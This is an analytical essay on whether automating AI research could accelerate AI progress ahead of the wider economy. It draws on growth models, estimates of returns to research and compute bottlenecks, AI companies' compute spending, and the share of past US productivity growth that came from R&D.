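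But other businesses know their own work too. An insurer may have decades of claims, know which were fraudulent, and give an AI system access to them. The AI company's head start matters most if only its own engineers can adapt a model to a new job. If a general model can learn the job from the insurer's manuals and old files, the insurer can do most of the adaptation itself, while thousands of other businesses do the same.

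### Competition between companies

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve itself, as Anthropic's core business plan. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious threat in an S-1, so the warning alone is weak evidence of where Anthropic will put its resources. But it fits the company's account of compute multipliers, which Anthropic considers a competitive advantage that others will find hard to copy.

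Other companies have the same goal. Hyperdimensional describes automated AI research as a public milestone for every leading AI company. Investors are also funding newcomers. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised $650 million and Inherent raised $50 million to pursue self-improving AI, while Ricursive raised $300 million for AI tools that design AI chips. This doesn't mean that self-improvement will work, because a company may invest simply out of fear of what would happen if a competitor succeeded first.

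Competitors can often copy a research lead, which reduces its value. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. Once the leader knows what works, a rival may be able to repeat it for a fraction of the cost. An October 2026 analysis listed by Epoch AI put the best freely downloadable model six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. A lead of that length would be worth much more if progress became very fast, so a company that expects AI research to greatly accelerate itself will worry less about being copied.

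Companies also compete for customers, which can pull them towards automating ordinary work. Mowshowitz partly attributes Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with others in practical use. Individual employees may have similar incentives. AI Prospects' *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that visible progress on established measures helps people's careers more than investing in infrastructure for an uncertain future. A researcher might get more credit for a better score on an office test than for a tool that helps colleagues run experiments.

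### What governments might want

A government may care more about power than about consumers' income. If so, it might want AI to work on chips, cyberattacks, cyberdefence, weapons and AI itself before shops and offices. Faster weapons research could give a country an advantage over its rivals even if automating offices would add more to its output.

National competition is a better reason to expect early automation in strategic industries than in research specifically. Research can produce the design for a new missile or chip, but a country needs factories to build the missile and fabrication plants to make the chip, and both need workers, materials and electricity. A government preparing for a long rivalry would therefore have good reasons to automate production and transport as well. It would also have to influence the companies that own or rent the computers AI runs on, which have their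 own plans for them.

### The case for selling AI widely

Erdil and Barnett think that more AI will go into ordinary work than into research, because ordinary work is the larger market. They estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. By that estimate, AI that could do only 5% of ordinary work, measured by wages, would have a market as large as all R&D labour. The market for automating AI research is smaller still, because AI research is part of R&D.

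Most of the benefits of research go to people other than those who pay for it. Competitors copy new products and customers benefit from lower prices, so a company has less reason to use AI for research than the total benefits would suggest. This is true of R&D in general, but it applies less to AI companies' own work. A company that finds a way to halve its training costs saves money immediately and can keep the method secret for a while.

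The need to pay for compute may matter more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, which can pay for research.

Anthropic will need much more revenue to pay for its computing capacity. The Tribune reports that the company's updated filing put its commitments to buy and lease capacity at about $895 billion, with about half due before December 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. An AI system that does research only inside Anthropic won't help pay these bills until its discoveries improve something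 the company sells or reduce its costs.

Investors can cover the gap for a while. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, enough to pay for those five deals for about 15 months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth in compute. But investors provide the money because they expect large sales later, so even a company whose main goal is to automate research has to make its AI useful to many people outside the laboratory.

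### How companies divide their compute

The best evidence of these priorities would be a record of how AI companies use their chips, but only partial figures exist. In separate estimates, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $1.8 billion for inference and about $5 billion for R&D compute. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports a roughly even split between the two. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. These estimates rest largely on press reports. Tom's Hardware calculated the half-year figures for Anthropic from the company's filing.

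| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least 51% | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 27% |

In Anthropic's half-years, the remainder is free access to Claude. OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's has risen.

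Anthropic's figures for 2026 are good evidence that it gives up sales now to develop better models. The company says that all its work shares the same compute, and that customers want more than it can supply. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost seven dollars of revenue, yet it used at least two thirds of its compute for other things.

The filing's figures are much weaker evidence that Anthropic is automating research first. Training a model to do office work counts as research in them, and so does an experiment that a person designed and ran. The filing also combines Anthropic's own use of Claude with training and research, so outsiders can't tell how much the company uses Claude internally, or how much of that use involves unreleased models.

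AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* separates the compute used to run AI researchers from other uses, which the filing doesn't do. It projects that the leading company will use only 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers, 35% for their experiments, and 20% to generate training data. Outside customers get about 20%, not far below Anthropic's figure for early 2026. But a company with human researchers could also reach that split if they needed enough compute for experiments and training.

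A sudden surge in customer demand can also take compute away from research, even at a company that plans to put research first. UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an investor newsletter, recounts that ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour in March 2025, during a craze for AI-generated images. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had borrowed capacity from its research division to meet the demand.

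Epoch AI finds that organisations other than the leading AI companies use much of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are growing. A bank, for example, can rent chips and run a freely available model to automate clerical work without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to finish automating research.

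## Can AI research speed itself up without the rest of the economy?

If an AI company can keep speeding up its research with better software and the chips it already has, AI research can get far ahead of the rest of the economy. If the research soon needs more chips, electricity and outside data, other industries will have to supply them, and AI can make those industries faster only by taking over work there too. *AI 2027* depends on a software feedback loop strong enough to run by itself. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett expect the loop to run short of compute, which is one of their main reasons for thinking broad automation will matter more.

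Both sides use much the same mathematics. They disagree mainly about how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

### When progress accelerates

Most models of AI research adapt a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is software efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of compute. *R* is research input, which for now means the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant.

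The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster software improves when there are more researchers. It is usually at most 1, because researchers working on the same problem at the same time repeat some of each other's work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI agents will do this too, and that they will repeat more work as a company uses more of them.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. Some gains are available only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

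When AI research is automated, a discovery can increase the number of researchers, which doesn't happen in an ordinary laboratory. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run 20,000. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if λ/β, which economists call the return to research, is greater than 1.

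Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. If the ratio is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If it is 0.8, each takes about 15% more. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, would take a little under three years at 1.2, five years at exactly 1, and about ten years at 0.8. (A λ of 1.2 breaks the usual limit of 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.83, the ratio is the same and each doubling takes about 11% less time.)

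Taken literally, the 1.2 case leads to infinite efficiency within four years. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is very hard to achieve because AI systems improve in steps, and each new version takes time to design, train and test. If every step takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. Training limits how short a step can be, since Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. Companies might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

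Ord also points out that this kind of model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but they don't become more intelligent. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because a company could also use some of its research to make the researchers more intelligent.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers usually estimate λ/β by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort grew over the same years. If both tripled every year, the ratio would be 1.

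Eth and Davidson (2025) make the best-known case for acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in a field and concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than that number was growing.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then simulated what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They estimated a 60% chance that AI would advance by more than three years' worth of progress at the current pace in a single year. They held compute constant and assumed that half of recent progress had come from better software, so software would have to make about six years' worth of its usual progress in that year.

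Epoch AI's researchers have produced both lower and higher estimates. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, returned to the question a year later. Tadepalli brings the results together:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
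| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4 but no central value. Most of the central values in the table are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

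Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 rests on little evidence. It is the growth rate of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, divided by the growth rate of staff at leading AI laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. The most direct evidence on efficiency is the fall in the compute that models need to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. It suggests that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, which would raise the ratio to 1.36. But it comes from a few freely downloadable models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on the compute needed for training.

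Tadepalli also doubts that a larger workforce is enough. The basic formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the field's most renowned researcher, which seems implausible. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Research accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up the research, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

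Capability seems to be improving quickly enough, since Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 and the threshold is 1. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations with efficiency growth in the fastest fifth, but in none of those with it in the slowest fifth. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too noisy and come from a time when people did most of the research.

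It is also hard to separate the effect of researchers from the effect of compute in these estimates. According to Erdil and Barnett, AI software has been improving three- to fourfold a year, and the compute used for experiments has been growing at a similar rate. If the extra experiments produced some of the improvement, an estimate that counts only researchers overstates their contribution. Erdil and Barnett think a self-sustaining software loop is about as likely as not if researchers are the only input that matters, which they don't believe.

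### What happens when compute runs short

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Economists often combine two such inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

*R* = [γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is compute for experiments and *L* is the number of researchers, human or artificial. The weight γ (gamma) measures the importance of compute. If γ is 0.3, 1% more compute initially raises research input by 0.3%. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily researchers can substitute for compute.

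If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and the term with *L* shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. So if compute stays fixed, research input can never rise above γ^(1/ρ) times its starting level. The table shows this limit for an elasticity of 0.7, with *K* and *L* both starting at 1.

| Number of researchers | Research input if γ = 0.5 | Research input if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
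| 10 times as many | 2.4 times | 3.9 times |
| 100 times as many | 3.7 times | 8.6 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 4.5 times | 12.7 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 17 times |

With equal weights, a tenfold increase in researchers multiplies research input by 2.4, and any number of researchers added after that could only about double it again. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, or an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, unlimited researchers could make software progress about 30 times as fast.

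Erdil and Barnett take the elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. They acknowledge knowing of no good estimate for AI research. They claim that an elasticity this low would make any software-only singularity stall before efficiency had risen tenfold.

The ceiling alone doesn't establish this, because it limits the speed of research, not the total amount of progress. If research input were stuck at five times its old level and ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), software would keep improving up to five times as fast as before, indefinitely. Erdil and Barnett therefore also need β to be positive. With λ and β both at 1, a fivefold increase in research input makes progress five times as fast at first, but progress returns to its original pace once software is five times as efficient. With β at 0.5, that happens only after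 a 25-fold improvement. Software keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly.

Whether acceleration ends within a tenfold improvement depends on the return to research (λ/β) and on γ. Suppose the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency, and λ/β is 1.9, the highest central estimate above. If γ is 0.3, acceleration stops when software is about six times as efficient as at the start. If γ is 0.5, progress never accelerates. So acceleration does not last beyond a tenfold improvement in either case. But if λ/β is 4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, acceleration lasts until software is 13 times as efficient with a γ of 0.5, and more than 90 times with a γ of 0.3.

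Erdil and Barnett's argument also assumes a fixed supply of compute, which is reasonable over a few months but not over several years. When compute is the bottleneck, research input can only grow as fast as compute in the long run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If λ/β is 1, software efficiency would then also grow about 3.3-fold a year, close to its recent pace. So if compute became the bottleneck, AI research would probably speed up temporarily, then return to about its current pace for as long as the chip supply kept growing.

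### Can researchers make up for a shortage of experiments?

A good researcher can save compute by choosing experiments carefully or by testing ideas on small models first. If these savings are large enough to push the elasticity above 1, compute doesn't impose a ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the conditions under which the loop accelerates. If the elasticity is above 1, λ/β has to be greater than 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, only the researchers' share counts, so (1 − γ) × λ/β has to be greater than 1. If it is below 1, lasting acceleration requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

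Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace researchers, and vice versa, companies should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher. The companies did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is not a bottleneck.

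But the largest models were growing too, so an experiment near their scale used more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their elasticity estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

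Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they filled gaps in the pay data from sources such as job advertisements. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models, which suggests a very different ratio. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio was constant, but it could badly distort the lower estimate if the true ratio changed over time.

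The higher estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the new result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1. It is still close enough that the true value could easily be above 1.

Over the history of AI, the amount of compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither compute nor researchers has become a hard limit. This gives some reason to doubt that the elasticity of substitution between raw compute and researchers is very low. The argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because those experiments have grown along with the supply of compute.

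Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might produce better methods. But research at the University of Chicago's XLab, described in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that better algorithms made initial training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If new algorithms help mainly when models are large, a company that stopped adding compute would eventually get little from them.

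However, AI researchers have spent years looking for methods that suit ever more compute, because they expected to have it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with fixed compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Academic labs already do this to some extent.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI systems already help research enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, making software 1% more efficient raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points, so a one-point gain takes about 15% more efficiency (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15). With a return to research of 1, the acceleration sustains itself if each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

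Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

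By this calculation, the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, though AI company staff may gain more than the workers METR surveyed.

The futurist Ramez Naam gave a similar estimate in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, arguing that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

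An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Early chatbots barely helped AI research, while the newest models write much of the code, so the latest points have probably contributed more to it than the first. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, the whole run still needs 50.5% of the original compute, so it is only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", in which progress is very fast until further improvements to the easier part add almost nothing to overall efficiency.

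METR found something similar when it had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found cheap improvements early on, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly, with each 1% of extra speed costing an estimated $2,500 or so in labour. The agent's results come from a single run on a small model, so they are only weak evidence that current agents run out of ideas sooner than people do.

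### Designing and making more chips

A company whose software loop is too weak might still be able to accelerate progress by getting AI to improve the hardware too. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes loops by how much of this work AI has to improve:

| Loop | What AI improves | What it still needs from other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Power and upkeep for existing computers |
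| Chip design | Software and the technology of chips | Existing factories to make the new chips |
| Chip production | Software, chip technology and manufacturing | Equipment, materials, buildings and power for more factories |

A software improvement can go into use almost immediately, but a new chip design has to be manufactured first, and more factories take years to build. Including hardware therefore slows the feedback loop, but it also removes the limit that concerns Erdil and Barnett, because more or better chips allow more experiments.

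The chip design loop could run without broad automation. AI could help a fairly small number of engineers design chips for existing factories while most offices and shops carried on as before. Erdil and Barnett argue that the chip production loop needs wider adoption, because AI could speed up the supply of chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the many industries that supply that chain. If AI research depends on the production loop, its automation can't get very far ahead of automation in the rest of the economy.

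AI companies can also buy more chips without automating the factories that make them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns a company more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better AI. This is already happening. The loop requires customers who find AI useful, but it doesn't require them to replace most of their workers or chipmakers to replace any.

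The economic loop also has limits. New factories take time to build even when the money is available, and AI companies need permission to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. In the longer run, growth in AI spending has to slow unless the economy that pays for it grows much faster.

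A little automation elsewhere in the economy might make up for a weak feedback loop in software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, in an economy that uses its higher output to fund more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. This is only a simulation, and the result depends on how strongly Davidson and colleagues assume that progress in one sector helps the others. But it suggests a middle position between the two views, in which AI research needs help from the rest of the economy long before AI does most of the work there.

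### Skills that may not transfer

An AI system only has to be good at AI research to keep the software loop going. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Better algorithms normally improve both. But if each gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities less than the last, AI research can accelerate while AI becomes useful in most other jobs only slowly.

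AI research might speed up before the rest of the economy because it gets quick, automatic feedback, while much other work, such as treating hospital patients, doesn't. Naam expects superhuman AI in what he calls highly verifiable domains, such as chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, where software can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly.

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text from the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress. To teach a model to run a warehouse or treat back pain, an AI company may need records that only warehouses and clinics can produce, and some of those records won't exist until someone has used AI there. If so, AI systems would have to spread through the economy to learn how to work in it, much as Erdil and Barnett expect.

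AI companies could still automate their own research first, but other work might not follow quickly. The length of that gap would depend partly on what the automated researchers discovered. Today's models need far more training data than people do and, as Naam notes, have trouble learning from experience once they are in use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system aimed only at improving its benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples. A model with that ability could pick up an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of records, and AI research would lose much of its advantage over other fields. The model would still have to wait for the results of its work. Even if it could learn from ten patients instead of 10,000, it would have no results until the treatment had worked or failed in those ten.

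## How much of past economic growth came from research and development?

The gain in output from automating research is limited by how much research contributes to output. In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett estimate that R&D produced about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity (output per hour worked) since 1988. They conclude that automating ordinary work would add much more to output than automating research.

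Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and TFP growth accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of that. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 points, according to official statistics. An academic study attributed a quarter of TFP growth to public R&D, which is another 0.2 points. Together, private and public R&D contributed an estimated 0.4 points a year, which is half of TFP growth and 21% of labour productivity growth (0.4 ÷ 1.9).

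### Checking the figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2024) reports that labour productivity in American private business outside farming grew 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2022. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points of that growth, and private R&D contributed 0.2. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which adds two more years of data, puts TFP's contribution at 0.9 points and R&D's still at 0.2.

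But the 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits that one firm's private research brings to other firms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Statisticians count what a drug company earns from its own discoveries separately, because they treat research as an asset that its owner holds, like a machine. The bureau advises counting both. The owners' part adds about 0.1 points a year, or 0.12 if we calculate it from the index in the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. Including it raises R&D's share of labour productivity growth from about a fifth to about a quarter.

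The spillover figure is also partly an assumption. The bureau adds up past research spending and allows for knowledge going out of date, but it can't observe how much other firms gain. According to older notes on its method, it assumed that private research earns a 30% return.

Public research is harder to assess, because governments may change research budgets for reasons that also affect productivity. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) reviewed major funding changes since the Second World War at five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They selected the changes that were unlikely to have been caused by other things that affect productivity, then tracked productivity for 15 years after each one. Extra money for civilian research raised business TFP, but the effect became clear only after eight to 15 years.

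Erdil and Barnett's "quarter" comes from the 2023 version of this study, as ITIF's *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023) confirms. The December 2025 version lowers the share to a fifth. The change hardly affects the calculation, since Fieldhouse and Mertens now put the contribution at 0.19 percentage points a year for both 1990–2009 and 2010–2021. They assign no contribution to military research, because their estimates of its effect ranged from negative to strongly positive.

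The choice of period makes more difference, because a calculation that starts in 1988 leaves out the years when public research contributed most. Public research added 0.48 percentage points a year to growth between 1947 and 1969, about two and a half times as much as it has since 1990. Spillovers from private research have fallen too, from 0.25 points a year in 2000–2007 to 0.14 in 2007–2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018).

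Combining the two sources gives this rough division of growth for 1987–2022:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More machines, buildings and software | 0.8 |
| Firms' own research, counted as capital | 0.1 |
| Changes in the workforce, such as more education | 0.3 |
| Spillovers from private research | 0.2 |
| Public research | about 0.2 |
| All other TFP growth | about 0.4 |
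| Total | 2.0 |

### What produced the rest

Capital deepening contributed the most. Computers and other information equipment alone added about 0.3 percentage points a year, as much as all the changes in the workforce combined.

The last 0.4 points are what remains after the other sources are subtracted. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of this to better management, learning by doing and the spread of known methods. A factory's workers usually build the hundredth aircraft faster than the first, and a hospital can copy another hospital's way of scheduling operations, without anyone doing formal research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lists economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses. The official figures don't divide the 0.4 points among these causes. Some of it may come from research that the table misses, such as work done abroad.

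Growth accounting records that firms bought more computers, but it leaves out the research that made chips good enough for computers to be worth buying. Learning by doing and the spread of known methods also depend on earlier research, since a hospital can only copy a technique that someone has invented. For this reason, some economists credit research with much more of past growth than the table shows.

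A standard growth model gives a rough idea of how much more. When a discovery raises TFP, machines become more profitable, so firms buy more of them until the extra profit is gone. If labour's output elasticity is 0.6 and capital's is 0.4, each point of TFP growth eventually adds 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 points, to growth in output per worker. The 0.4 points of TFP growth from research would then account for nearly 0.7 points of growth in output per worker, a third of the total. If all TFP growth came from research, the share would be two thirds.

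In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) use a model close to that second case, in which growth comes from people creating ideas. They acknowledge that some TFP growth may have come from moving resources to better uses. Erdil and Barnett call the assumption that growth comes from ideas unsupported. They argue that research is unlikely to explain most of TFP, because TFP differs between places and periods for many reasons that seem important. This is a good argument against the two-thirds figure, but not against the one-third figure, which uses Erdil and Barnett's own estimate of what research adds to TFP and changes only how much of the growth from machines is attributed to research.

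### Ten times the workers or ten times the research

Erdil and Barnett compare output elasticities to estimate what more research would add, because R&D's share of past growth doesn't show this. They estimate an elasticity of about 0.6 for labour and about a fifth of that, or 0.12, for R&D. They also consider a higher value of 0.3 for R&D, which they derive from the estimates of Bloom and colleagues.

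If an elasticity stays constant, multiplying an input by ten multiplies output by ten raised to the power of the elasticity:

| Input multiplied by ten | Output elasticity | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.6 | 4.0 times |
| R&D, Erdil and Barnett's estimate | 0.12 | 1.3 times |
| R&D, based on Bloom and colleagues | 0.3 | 2.0 times |

Erdil and Barnett don't derive their elasticity of 0.12, but other data support a similar figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the research capital of private business grew by 4.6% a year. If that capital contributed about 0.33 percentage points a year to growth, including spillovers, its elasticity is about 0.07. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 0.06 for civilian public research, which brings the total to 0.13. This is only a rough check, because the bureau measures the stock of research differently when it estimates spillovers.

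The higher value comes from a long-run comparison of research effort and growth. Bloom and colleagues divided American spending on research and similar work by the pay of highly educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. This number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by almost half, so each researcher contributed about one forty-first as much to the growth rate by the end of the period. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

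Bloom and colleagues describe this with the previous section's formula for AI software, but set λ to 1. For the whole economy, they find that β, which measures how much harder further progress becomes, is 3.4. So in the long run, productivity grows about 0.3 times (1/3.4) as fast as research effort.

Most estimates of the same ratio for software are near or above 1, so AI research may respond to extra effort much more strongly than research in general. Computer chips are a more extreme case, with a β of only 0.2, which means that 1% more research eventually raises the number of transistors on a chip by 5%. A single elasticity for all R&D hides these very large differences between fields, although doubling the transistors on a chip or the efficiency of AI software doesn't double economic output.

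Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, mainly with evidence from American farming. They agree, however, that research effort has grown much faster than productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also argues against the claim. If the difficulty of further progress rises more slowly than Bloom and colleagues think, the elasticity of research is higher than 0.3.

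### The value of one more researcher

At either elasticity, a tenfold increase in labour adds more output than a tenfold increase in research. But the labour increase takes about 20 times as many additional workers, based on Erdil and Barnett's estimate of what the country spends on each kind of labour.

In a hypothetical economy with 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, adding 1% to the ordinary workforce takes 20 people and raises output by 0.6%, or 0.03% per person. Adding 1% to the research workforce takes one person and raises output by 0.12%, so an extra researcher adds four times as much as an extra ordinary worker. If adding 1% to the research workforce raised output by 0.3% instead (an elasticity of 0.3), an extra researcher would add ten times as much.

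This advantage shrinks as the number of researchers grows. Suppose an AI worker can do either kind of job as well as a person. At an elasticity of 0.12, output rises most if the first 300 AI workers all go into research, bringing the number of researchers to 400. After that, five of every six new AI workers should do ordinary jobs. At an elasticity of 0.3, the first 900 should go into research, and after that two of every three should do ordinary jobs.

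So with the same elasticities, AI workers add more to output in research while they are scarce, and in ordinary work once they are plentiful. Erdil and Barnett are right that most of a very large AI workforce would add more to output outside research, but their figures don't show that this holds for the first AI workers.

Several things could change the result of this arithmetic. The ratio of 20 to 1 compares spending, and researchers usually earn more than average, so they make up less than a twentieth of the workforce. The fourfold advantage is therefore per dollar of wages, not per worker. The R&D elasticity of 0.12 also reflects the contribution of laboratories and equipment. If researchers' own work accounts for only half of it, the advantage falls from fourfold to twofold.

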